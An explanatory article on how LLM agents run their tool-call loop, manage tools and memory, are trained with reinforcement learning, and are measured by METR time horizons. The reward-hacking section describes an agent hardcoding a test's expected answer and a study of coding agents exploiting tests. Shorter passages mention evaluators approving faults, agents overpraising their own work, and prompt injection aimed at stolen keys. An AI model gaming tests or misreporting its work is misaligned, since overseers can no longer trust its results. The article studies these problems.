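An agent works by running one short cycle over and over. The harness sends the model the user's instruction and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model writes some reasoning and usually a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something, such as run a program or send a message. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle as the core of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In simplified code it looks like this:

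```
history = [instructions, list of tools, task]
repeat:
    output = model(history)
    add output to history
    if output contains no tool call:
        show output to the user and stop
    if the call needs approval and the user refuses:
        result = "refused"
    else:
        result = run(tool call)
    add result to history
    if history is nearly full:
        history = shorten(history)
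    if the budget has run out:
        stop
```

An agent usually stops when the model writes a message without a tool call. In Codex, such a message hands control back to the user, and it might announce that the work is finished or ask a question. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before that happens. Because the model decides when the job is done, an agent can stop with the job half finished.

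Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, wrote the cycle as a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action:

π(aₜ | cₜ), where cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, oₜ is the latest observation, and cₜ is the whole history up to that point. The model is fixed during a run (one attempt at a task), so its choices at steps 3 and 7 differ only because the history has changed and because the software picks tokens with some randomness. Much of the engineering of agents is therefore about what goes into the history.

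ReAct also counted reasoning as a kind of action. It enlarged the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is all possible text. A "thought" from L changes nothing in the outside world, but it joins the history and affects every later choice.

### A bug fix in eight steps

Suppose a public library's software has a failing test, and a developer tells an agent to fix the program without changing the test. The outputs in this fictional example look like those of real tools.

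| Step | Model's reasoning | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | See how the test fails. | `pytest tests/test_fees.py` | `test_late_fee FAILED: assert 1.5 == 2.0` |
| 2 | Find out what the test expects. | `cat tests/test_fees.py` | Book due 28 Feb 2024 at 18:00, returned 3 Mar at 09:00; expected fee €2.00, at €0.50 a day |
| 3 | The fee is one day short, and 2024 was a leap year. The program may be skipping 29 February. | `grep -rn "28" src/` | `src/dates.py:12: MONTH_DAYS = [31, 28, 31, ...` |
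| 4 | That looks like the cause. Give February 29 days in leap years. | Edit `src/dates.py` | `1 file changed` |
| 5 | Check the fix. | `pytest tests/test_fees.py` | `test_late_fee FAILED: assert 1.5 == 2.0` |
| 6 | The fee hasn't moved at all, so the fee code may not use that table. Undo the edit and read the fee code. | `git restore src/dates.py; cat src/fees.py` | `days = (returned - due).days`, then `return days * 0.50` |
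| 7 | The gap is 3 days and 15 hours, and `.days` drops the hours. Compare calendar dates instead. | Edit `src/fees.py` | `1 file changed` |
| 8 | Make sure nothing else broke. | `pytest` | `42 passed` |

The model then writes a message explaining the fix, with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

The leap-year theory was reasonable, and step 3 seemed to confirm it. A chatbot might well have given it as the answer and stopped. The agent ran the test again and got the same 1.5, which was strong evidence that the theory was wrong. A worse agent could have ignored that evidence and spent the next ten steps perfecting the table of months. The table may still cause a bug elsewhere in the program, so a good agent would mention it in the final message.

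### The first agents of this kind

For its main results, ReAct used PaLM-540B, a large Google model, with no extra training. The prompt (the text sent to the model) included up to six hand-written examples of solved tasks, and the model continued in the same style. For factual questions, the model could only search for a Wikipedia page, find a phrase on the page, and finish with an answer, so it could not change anything.

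ReAct's results were mixed. On a fact-checking benchmark it scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for the same model reasoning without search. On questions that needed several Wikipedia pages it scored slightly lower, 27.4% against 29.4%. Its biggest success was in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, where it beat earlier systems trained on many more examples by 34 percentage points. Yao and colleagues read a sample of failed runs on the Wikipedia questions and attributed 47% to bad reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. In another 23%, the search had returned nothing useful. The researchers stopped runs after at most seven steps because further steps did not help.

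*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success to examples that closely resembled the task, and reports that trivial changes, such as swapping in synonyms, could disrupt its performance. This seriously weakens the claim that mixing reasoning with action made the model better at planning. It matters less for the loop itself, because an agent has to see the results of its actions to notice, as at step 5, that a fix did nothing.

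AutoGPT brought the loop to a wide audience in March 2023. Toran Bruce Richards built it around OpenAI's GPT-4. The user typed in a goal and up to five sub-goals, which the program split into smaller tasks and worked through using web searches and files. It was hugely popular but not very reliable. TechTarget gives the example of a user who asks for research on waterproof shoes, but the agent looks only at shoelaces. AutoGPT also tended to repeat sub-tasks it had already done, and the user paid for every call to the model. Developers blamed its poor memory, particularly its limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time.

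### Planning and replanning

In most current agents, a plan is just more text in the history. Codex has a tool called `update_plan`, which takes a task list and an optional explanation. The model can call it at the start and again whenever the plan changes. To replan at step 6 of the library example, the model only has to write a new plan, because its later choices depend on that text.

Longer jobs may get a separate planning stage. In a March 2026 post on building whole applications, Anthropic describes a planner agent that turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. From a one-sentence request for a tool for making retro video games, the planner listed 16 features and divided the work into ten stages. Without a planner, the building agent started coding straight away and made a less ambitious program. The planner had instructions to avoid detailed technical decisions,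 because a mistake in one would carry over into everything built on it.

Dividing the task into stages was a workaround that Claude Opus 4.5 needed to stay coherent. The next version, Opus 4.6, worked for over two hours without it, and Anthropic removed it from the harness. Developers have to keep retesting parts like this, because each is built on the assumption that the model can't do something on its own.

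Planning mostly fails when an agent settles on a wrong idea early and doesn't revise it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model labelled the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and studying only failed runs can't show how often agents recover. Still, Yao and colleagues saw the same weakness in 2022.

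### Tools

An agent calls a tool by giving its name and some inputs, and the tool returns a result, usually as text. Codex's main tool runs commands in a shell, the text interface programmers use to control a computer. It takes the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit, and returns whatever the command prints. The agent uses this tool for six of the eight steps in the library example, and for all eight if it also edits files by command.

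Tools fail for ordinary reasons, such as a crashed machine or a dropped connection. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that runs agents on the company's own infrastructure and is built to recover from such failures. The harness keeps the sandbox (the sealed-off environment where the agent runs code) separate from the loop and treats it like any other tool. If the sandbox fails, the model receives an error message and can request a new one. If the harness itself crashes, a replacement reads the saved log and continues from the last event.

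Some software has no convenient text interface, so agents also work through the screen. The model receives a picture of the page and replies with clicks and keystrokes, as OpenAI's Operator did when it launched in January 2025. This lets an agent use websites designed for people, but working this way is slow, and the agent can only check what it can perceive. In Anthropic's experiments, an agent tested a music program by clicking through it in a browser. It found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything, but it could not hear the music to judge its quality.

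The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes an MCP server as a lightweight program that offers agents data or services, such as a calendar or a database. With the standard, developers don't have to write a new connection for every combination of agent and service.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how a model uses tools on a server. The harness asks the server for a list of its tools, including each one's name, description and accepted inputs, and passes the list to the model. If the user asks about the weather, the model might pick `get_weather` and supply "New York" as the location. The harness sends the call to the server, which returns "72°F" and "partly cloudy", and then adds that text to the history.

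Agents are designed to use error messages to correct their mistakes. When an agent tries to book a flight for a date in the past, the server can reply that the date must be in the future and state today's date, so the model can correct the date and try again. The harness may also pass on errors about the request itself, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, but models are less likely to recover from those.

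The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, so a server can no longer rely on the connection to link one call to the next. A shopping agent, for example, calls `create_basket`, gets back an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, and has to include that identifier every time it adds an item. The announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports that this works better than keeping the information hidden in the connection, because the model can see the identifier and pass it between tools. But the agent can lose track of its basket if the identifier drops out of its history.

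Adding tools does not always improve an agent. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists overlapping tools among the most common causes of failure. If an engineer can't tell which of two tools suits a situation, the model probably can't either.

### Memory

The history grows with every step, and Codex sends all of it to the model each time. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 100 steps produces a history of 100,000 tokens but sends 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05 million tokens in total. Providers avoid most of the extra computation by reusing their work on the earlier text, but they can do this only if that text is unchanged. An early Codex bug listed MCP tools in an inconsistent order, which forced the model to process old text again.

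Reusing computation reduces the work of processing a long history, but the history still fills up the context window. As the window fills, the model recalls information from it less accurately, which Anthropic calls "context rot." A larger window therefore only partly solves the problem.

The most common remedy is compaction, in which a model summarises the history and the agent continues from the summary. Codex does this automatically once the history passes a set length. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps design decisions, unsolved bugs and the five files it opened most recently, and discards repetitive tool outputs. It is hard to know which details will matter later. In the library example, if the summary included the fix to the fee calculation but left out the suspicious table of months, the agent would miss the second bug.

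An agent can also write notes to a file and read them back later. Anthropic describes an agent playing Pokémon that kept maps, lists of achievements and running counts across thousands of game steps, and used them to carry on after its context was cleared. Notes, like summaries, work only if they include the right information. Managed Agents reduces the risk of losing information by keeping a complete log outside the context window, so the harness can fetch events that a summary left out.

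Another approach is to restart the agent with an empty context window and a handover note. Anthropic needed this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to end its work too early when it seemed to be approaching its context limit. Opus 4.5 no longer did this, so the restarts became unnecessary.

Agents can also carry memory from one job to the next. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes "dreaming", a feature introduced in May 2026 that goes through an agent's past sessions between jobs, looks for recurring mistakes and useful methods, and updates the agent's stored notes. The next run starts with better information. A developer can choose to review the changes first, which seems wise, since a wrong lesson in the notes would affect every later run.

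### Self-checking

The library agent could check its work easily because the test either passed or failed. But 42 passing tests show only that the program does what those tests cover. Under the new code, a book due at 18:00 and returned at 09:00 the next morning incurs a 50-cent late fee, where before there was none. Someone should ask the library whether it wants this change.

Many tasks have no such test, and agents are bad judges of their own output. Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. It got better results by having a separate agent check the work. This second agent opened the finished program in a browser, used it as a customer would and sent back a list of faults.

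When a single agent built the retro game maker, the game's characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls. With the planner and evaluator, the game was playable, at more than 20 times the cost. Because this was only one comparison and the planner was added along with the evaluator, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from checking.

Early versions of the evaluator would find a real fault, dismiss it as minor and approve the work anyway. Its judgements roughly matched the engineer's only after several rounds of changes to its instructions, and it still missed bugs in less obvious parts of the program. Managed Agents now offers a similar grader, which scores the work against the developer's written criteria without seeing the first agent's reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, the grader raised success rates by up to 10 points.

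### Permission requests

A harness can ask the user to approve a tool call before carrying it out. If the user refuses, the model can receive the refusal as the call's result and look for another way to do the task. Codex begins each conversation by telling the model which folders it may change, what network access it has and when it should ask for approval. A sandbox limits what the model's shell commands can do.

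How often an agent asks for permission depends on its settings. Stein argues that these settings determine an agent's autonomy, while its tools determine what actions are possible. Claude Code, for instance, has a mode named "dangerously-skip-permissions". The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

The July 2026 version of MCP also lets a tool request confirmation during a call. The server returns its question, and the harness gets an answer from the user and repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this before an agent creates a project that costs money or runs a command that would delete data.

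These protections have gaps. Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Approval also gives little protection if the agent can reach passwords it shouldn't have. In an early design of Managed Agents, code the model wrote ran in the same sandbox as the access keys for outside services. An attacker could hide an instruction in a document, a technique called prompt injection, and needed only to get the model to read those keys. Anthropic moved the keys out of the sandbox, so the agent can use a service without handling its key.

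### Sub-agents

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent launches to handle part of its task. It receives a written brief and its own empty context window, and it returns a short report. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens on its search and send back only 1,000 to 2,000. Sub-agents therefore save memory as well as allowing work to be done in parallel. Managed Agents lets a lead agent give each one a different model, instructions and tools. When a service breaks down, for example, separate sub-agents can check the error logs, recent software changes and customer complaints at the same time.

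The library agent could have used a sub-agent after step 7 to search the program for other places that count days in the same faulty way. The sub-agent might read thousands of lines and report four files. If it missed a fifth, the lead agent couldn't tell from the report. Each sub-agent in Managed Agents keeps a record of what it has done, so the lead agent can go back to it with questions, but the lead agent first needs some reason to doubt the list.

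## How models are trained to pursue goals over many steps

The harness runs the loop, but the model has to choose a good action at each step, and a model trained only to predict text is bad at this. Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Most of that writing is finished work. A published program, for example, rarely comes with the commands its programmer typed, the error messages, or the time spent working in the wrong file. This training also gives the model no feedback on what its own output would have led to.

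An agent therefore lacks practice at the decisions that matter most. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) lists these as when to call a tool, which one to call, what inputs to give it, how to recover from an error, and when the task is complete. A wrong early decision may not show up until many turns later, and an agent that stops too soon can still write a fluent closing message. Small error rates also compound. If each step is right 99% of the time and no mistake can be undone, a run of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) treat this calculation as a useful baseline but warn that real runs don't follow it closely.

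Developers often start with imitation. They collect runs in which a stronger agent succeeded and train the model to predict that agent's actions. In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) did this with a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. They had a stronger model, Kimi K3, attempt their coding tasks and kept the 40,820 runs that passed every test.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks itself, and training adjusts it towards whatever earned a higher score. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, thinks this works so well because the model learns only from whether its answer was right, while imitation pushes it to match every token of an example, most of which don't matter. He also thinks earlier training on synthetic reasoning gets a model about 80% of the way, so reinforcement learning is refining a model that is already quite good. His views appear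 in 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese summary of a September 2026 podcast discussion.

### One round of training

A round starts with a verifiable task, meaning one whose success software can check. Zhang and colleagues built such tasks from 100,000 substantial changes to 10,000 real software projects. For each task, they rewound the project to just before the change and gave the agent a description of what to build. They then ran the programmers' own tests for the change, along with the older tests to check that the agent hadn't broken existing features. A run scored 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise.

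The model attempts the same task several times, each time in a fresh sandbox, and the randomness in picking tokens makes the runs differ. The training program then compares each run's score with the others in its group. The standard method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and *Dr. MAS* (2026) gives its formula for whole agent runs:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ, where σ² = (1/N) Σ (Rᵢ − μ)²

Rᵢ is the score of run i, N is the number of runs, μ is their mean score and σ is the standard deviation. Aᵢ is called the advantage of run i.

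Suppose the model tries the library bug from the previous section four times, and only one attempt passes. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25. The variance is (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4 = 0.1875, which makes σ about 0.433. The successful run gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

The program now adjusts the parameters to make the tokens the model wrote in the successful run more likely, and those in the failed runs less likely, in proportion to these numbers. It ignores text returned by tools, since the model didn't write it. A cap keeps each update small. With a cap of 20%, a token in the successful run that had a probability of 0.20 gets no further push once its probability passes 0.24. The updated model then moves on to the next tasks.

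The formula gives rare successes higher scores. If a fraction p of the group succeeds, each success gets √((1 − p) / p), which is +2.65 for one success in eight and only +0.38 for seven in eight. If every run fails or every run succeeds, all the scores equal the mean and the model learns nothing from that round. A model therefore needs many attempts to learn from a very hard task. If it solves a task 0.5% of the time, it has about a 4% chance of even one success in eight attempts. Each success makes the next more likely, so progress on a single task can be abrupt. Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the company Baseten, said in the same discussion that the success rate on one task can jump from 0.5% to 90%.

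### One score for hundreds of actions

Plain GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage. In the library example, the agent wasted two steps on a theory about leap years before it found the real fault. If that run passes, the mistaken edit to the table of months gets +1.73, the same as the edit that fixed the bug. Another run might open the right file immediately but fail because of a typing slip, and the good decision would get −0.58. It takes many runs for these errors to partly cancel, which happens because the leap-year theory will also turn up in plenty of failed runs.

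Working out which actions deserve the credit is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as tasks get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) traces how they have lengthened. In 2022 and 2023, developers mostly trained models on human ratings of single replies, around 500 tokens long. They then began training models on mathematics problems with checkable answers, where the reasoning could run to 30,000 tokens. Agent runs now commonly reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens over 10 to 100 or more turns, but still get only one score at the end. If a model makes one wrong call at turn 3, dozens of correct actions after it can receive the same penalty.

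AlphaGo largely avoided this problem. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*, its search through possible continuations suggested a better move at every turn, which gave it a separate training target for each decision. Language-model agents mostly learn from less detailed feedback.

The obvious remedy is to score the steps as well as the result. Chen and colleagues describe an influential experiment on mathematics problems in which judging each line of reasoning worked significantly better than judging only the answer. But the experiment needed 800,000 human labels, and collecting labels for every kind of agent task would be too expensive. Researchers therefore use another model as the judge. In Marathoner's training, a language model divides each finished run into phases and looks for exceptionally valuable work, such as finding and fixing an important hidden bug. A run with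 such work in its second half earns an extra 0.5, so the model can still learn something from a group in which all eight runs failed. Adding this bonus to a simpler version of the recipe produced a modest gain on FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very hard programming problems, raising the score from 22.7 to 24.6.

Difficulty matters too. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents that search for information, starting them with a small allowance of tool calls and raising it to 75 turns as they improve. An untrained agent tends to lose the right direction early, so a large allowance mostly prolongs its failures. Zhang and colleagues mixed easy, medium and hard tasks. They also chained five unrelated tasks into one, so that the agent had to keep working after finishing something substantial.

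It is unclear how much of this long practice is necessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that models may do worse when they work with a longer context than they trained on, while O'Neill thinks skills carry over to longer tasks to some extent. Marathoner's scores kept rising as the number of reinforcement learning tasks increased from 1,000 to 8,000. The full training process, including imitation, raised the model's score from 10.2 to 26.4 on FrontierSWE, where its runs averaged 3.56 hours.

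### An experiment with search agents

In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested a way to assign credit that takes less computation. Their agents answered questions that need several searches. One illustrative question asks when Catherine died but identifies her only by Franco Silva's birthplace, so the agent has to find his birthplace first.

Each time the agent compacts its history into a summary, it also cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. The training program compares these citations across the group of runs. If the agent cites similar turns in at least two successful runs and no failed run, the program gives those turns extra credit. If the agent cites similar turns in at least two failed runs and no successful run, the program can increase the penalty for them. Turns cited in both kinds of run get no bonus, since it isn't clear that they helped. No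 human or outside judge has to label any steps.

The researchers used 747 questions for training and kept 83 for testing. They trained two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that had already received general training beyond text prediction, and repeated each training run three times. Another model graded the answers.

| Training | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.6% | 10.8% |
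| Plain GRPO | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Summaries, same credit for every turn | 32.1% | 36.9% |
| Summaries, credit by turn (Self-Credit) | 40.6% | 47.0% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning, which made the small model much better than the untrained model four times its size. The full method added another 13 points for the small model. About 4 of those points seem to come from the summaries and the rest from assigning credit more precisely. The test had only 83 questions, so 13 points is about 11 questions and the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but the larger model shows the same pattern.

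The details of the scoring mattered a lot. When the researchers removed the penalties for repeated failures, the small model dropped to 26.5%, slightly worse than plain GRPO. It had learned to search too much and never commit to an answer, probably because citing more searches earned more credit.

### Why code and mathematics come first

This training requires a score that software can produce thousands of times, using little computing power each time. Software can score code by running tests, and many mathematics problems have answers or proofs that a computer can check.

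Training an agent on a task requires a way to replay the same situation many times, as well as a way to check whether the agent succeeded. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls replayable tasks "grindable" and uses the idea to explain why agents had improved more slowly at using websites than at coding. A thousand agents can each practise on an identical copy of a program. It is also easy to verify whether an agent ordered the right item on Amazon, but the company would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Today's models need this repetition because they learn so little from each attempt.

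Developers can copy a website for an agent to practise on, but nobody can rerun a court case, an election campaign or the founding of a company a thousand times from the same starting point, changing one decision each time. The result may also take years, and by then it depends on much besides the agent's choices.

In science, an early check can also give the wrong answer. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* uses the example of the Earth's motion around the Sun. Ancient Athenians rejected the idea because it implied that the stars should shift slightly in the sky over the year, and they saw no shift. Astronomers first measured it in 1838. When Copernicus revived the theory in 1543, its predictions were less accurate than those of the old Earth-centred theory. Training that scored theories on accuracy would have pushed an AI model away from the better one.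 This argument concerns broad theories and applies much less to scientific work that can be tested quickly, such as speeding up a simulation.

AI companies are betting that skills learned on verifiable tasks will carry over to other tasks. The evidence so far is mixed. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Millidge thinks it unlikely that AI will become extremely good at everything people put into a training environment but still struggle outside it, because reinforcement learning already produces some general improvement. *ToolSpace* (2026) gives some reason for caution. Small models that had practised in one environment at a time learned to write tool calls correctly, but still scored below 10 on benchmarks of long office tasks that combined several systems. Training on synthetic tasks that did combine them raised a larger model's score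 on one of these benchmarks from 8.2 to 45.8. This suggests that models can learn to do such tasks, but need practice on fairly similar ones.

### Training without an automatic check

For work such as writing or giving advice, a rubric usually replaces the test. A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge model applies, so the score depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the judge while keeping the same rubric meaningfully changed what the trained model learned.

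Experts would be better judges, but they don't have time to mark thousands of runs. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) covers a case where only a specialist can tell whether a search query is good, because a good query depends on regulations and the institution's own vocabulary. The specialists do a small, fixed amount of work. The researchers turn it into scoring criteria, which they combine with automatic measures of what the search found.

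Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, rely on the fact that judging a story is easier than writing one, even for the same model. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on short fiction and used a frozen copy of that model as the judge. The judge compares two stories at a time on one criterion, and a story's score is the share of the other stories it beats. Every 100 training steps, a new criterion is added and given half the weight, while the older ones share the rest. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time.

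The method improved results on writing short stories, a task with no right answer. But readers can compare two short stories in minutes, so this is far from showing that the method works for an agent that spends weeks on a business plan.

Models can also learn from real use. Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of a lab's computing power goes to serving users, and complains that the models learn almost nothing from it. O'Neill gives the example of Composer, a model from the coding company Cursor. Every five hours, Cursor runs internal tests on an updated version and replaces the old one if the new one does better. O'Neill also warns that hundreds of small updates by imitation can make a model forget general skills. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but each update adds little new knowledge.

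### Reward hacking

Training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, even if it isn't what the developers wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to get the score without doing the intended work. This can happen without any intent to deceive.

In the library example, the test checks that the fee for one book is €2.00. An agent could pass it and score 1 by adding a line of code that returns €2.00 for exactly that book's dates, without fixing the bug. If the other seven runs in the group tried to fix the bug honestly and failed, the cheating run would get the full +2.65, because GRPO reinforces a success most strongly when it is rare, regardless of how it was achieved.

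Real tests have gaps like this. SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark made from real software faults. Chen and colleagues cite an inspection which found that about 31% of the fixes that passed its tests did so only because the tests were too weak to catch their mistakes.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studied the problem in coding agents. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. They then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. An agent that followed the instructions would fail, so any agent that passed had exploited the test. Some versions of the model had first gone through character training, which is meant to give a model stable values, but this did not prevent the reward hacking. The researchers chose the hackable tasks on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. It does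 suggest that developers can't rely on instilling good values beforehand to make up for a faulty score.

Rubrics have the same weakness. When Motwani and colleagues trained their story writer against a fixed rubric, its training score rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. They responded by adding new criteria over time, since a trick that satisfies one criterion may not satisfy the next. Marathoner's bonus for valuable late work may have a similar loophole, because an agent could in principle earn it by delaying the fix for a serious bug until the second half of the run.

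## How long a task agents can finish

Training has made agents better at long tasks. The most widely cited measure of this progress comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed rating each agent by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much sooner.

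### How METR measures it

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing stock trades run 30 times faster.

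METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they could. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no human measurement. Each agent tried each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a pass or a fail.

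The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5. A computer finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at any other success rate:

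horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, so its β is roughly 0.6. On its curve, it has an 82% chance of finishing a one-hour task and a 40% chance of finishing a 24-hour task.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would fix only some of its failures. Completing many short jobs doesn't give an agent a long horizon either, because METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

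### The trend

| Model | Year | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | about 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

The figure for GPT-2 comes from Kwa and colleagues, and the figures for the next three models come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). They attributed the growth partly to agents getting better at adapting to their own mistakes. In the failures they sampled, a GPT-4 model repeated a failed action in 12 of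 31, and o1 did so in 2 of 32.

In early 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Within months, the new tasks were also barely hard enough to measure the best models. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours. When METR added that model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

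METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

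Small differences in doubling time add up quickly over a year:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

If the horizon starts at a 40-hour week and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 400 hours in a year and a full work year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, it would take more than three years to reach a work year.

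*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the 1.1 release, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of AI companies' computing budgets. The November figure shows little sign of a slowdown so far. It implies slower growth than the 89-day estimate, but that estimate came from only a few models and a different set of tasks.

Forecasters have struggled to keep up. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours the next month. Cotra (2026) then raised the guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The reported horizon of a work week is at the top of the January range and well short of the revised guess, but the comparison is rough because the set of tasks is new.

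The speed-up may not extend to every kind of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. It saw no acceleration on a fourth measure, which gave models no outside tools, but it had little data from before the change.

### From half the time to nearly always

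Succeeding half the time is not enough for most jobs. Marcus made this objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026, when the Mythos Preview result caused alarm online. He argued that reliability is the central problem with generative AI, and that a chart of 50% success does not address it.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple way to estimate how far an agent's horizon shrinks when the work has to be more reliable. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counting minutes by how long a person would take. Its success rate then falls in the same way as the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample:

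p = 2^(−t/T)

T is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

Rearranging the formula gives a horizon of T × ln p / ln 0.5 for any success rate p. For an agent with a half-life of 16 hours:

| Success rate | Share of T | Horizon |
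|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 0.322 | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 0.152 | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 83 seconds |

Ord used the seven-month doubling time to estimate that the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, those delays are about six and 22 months.

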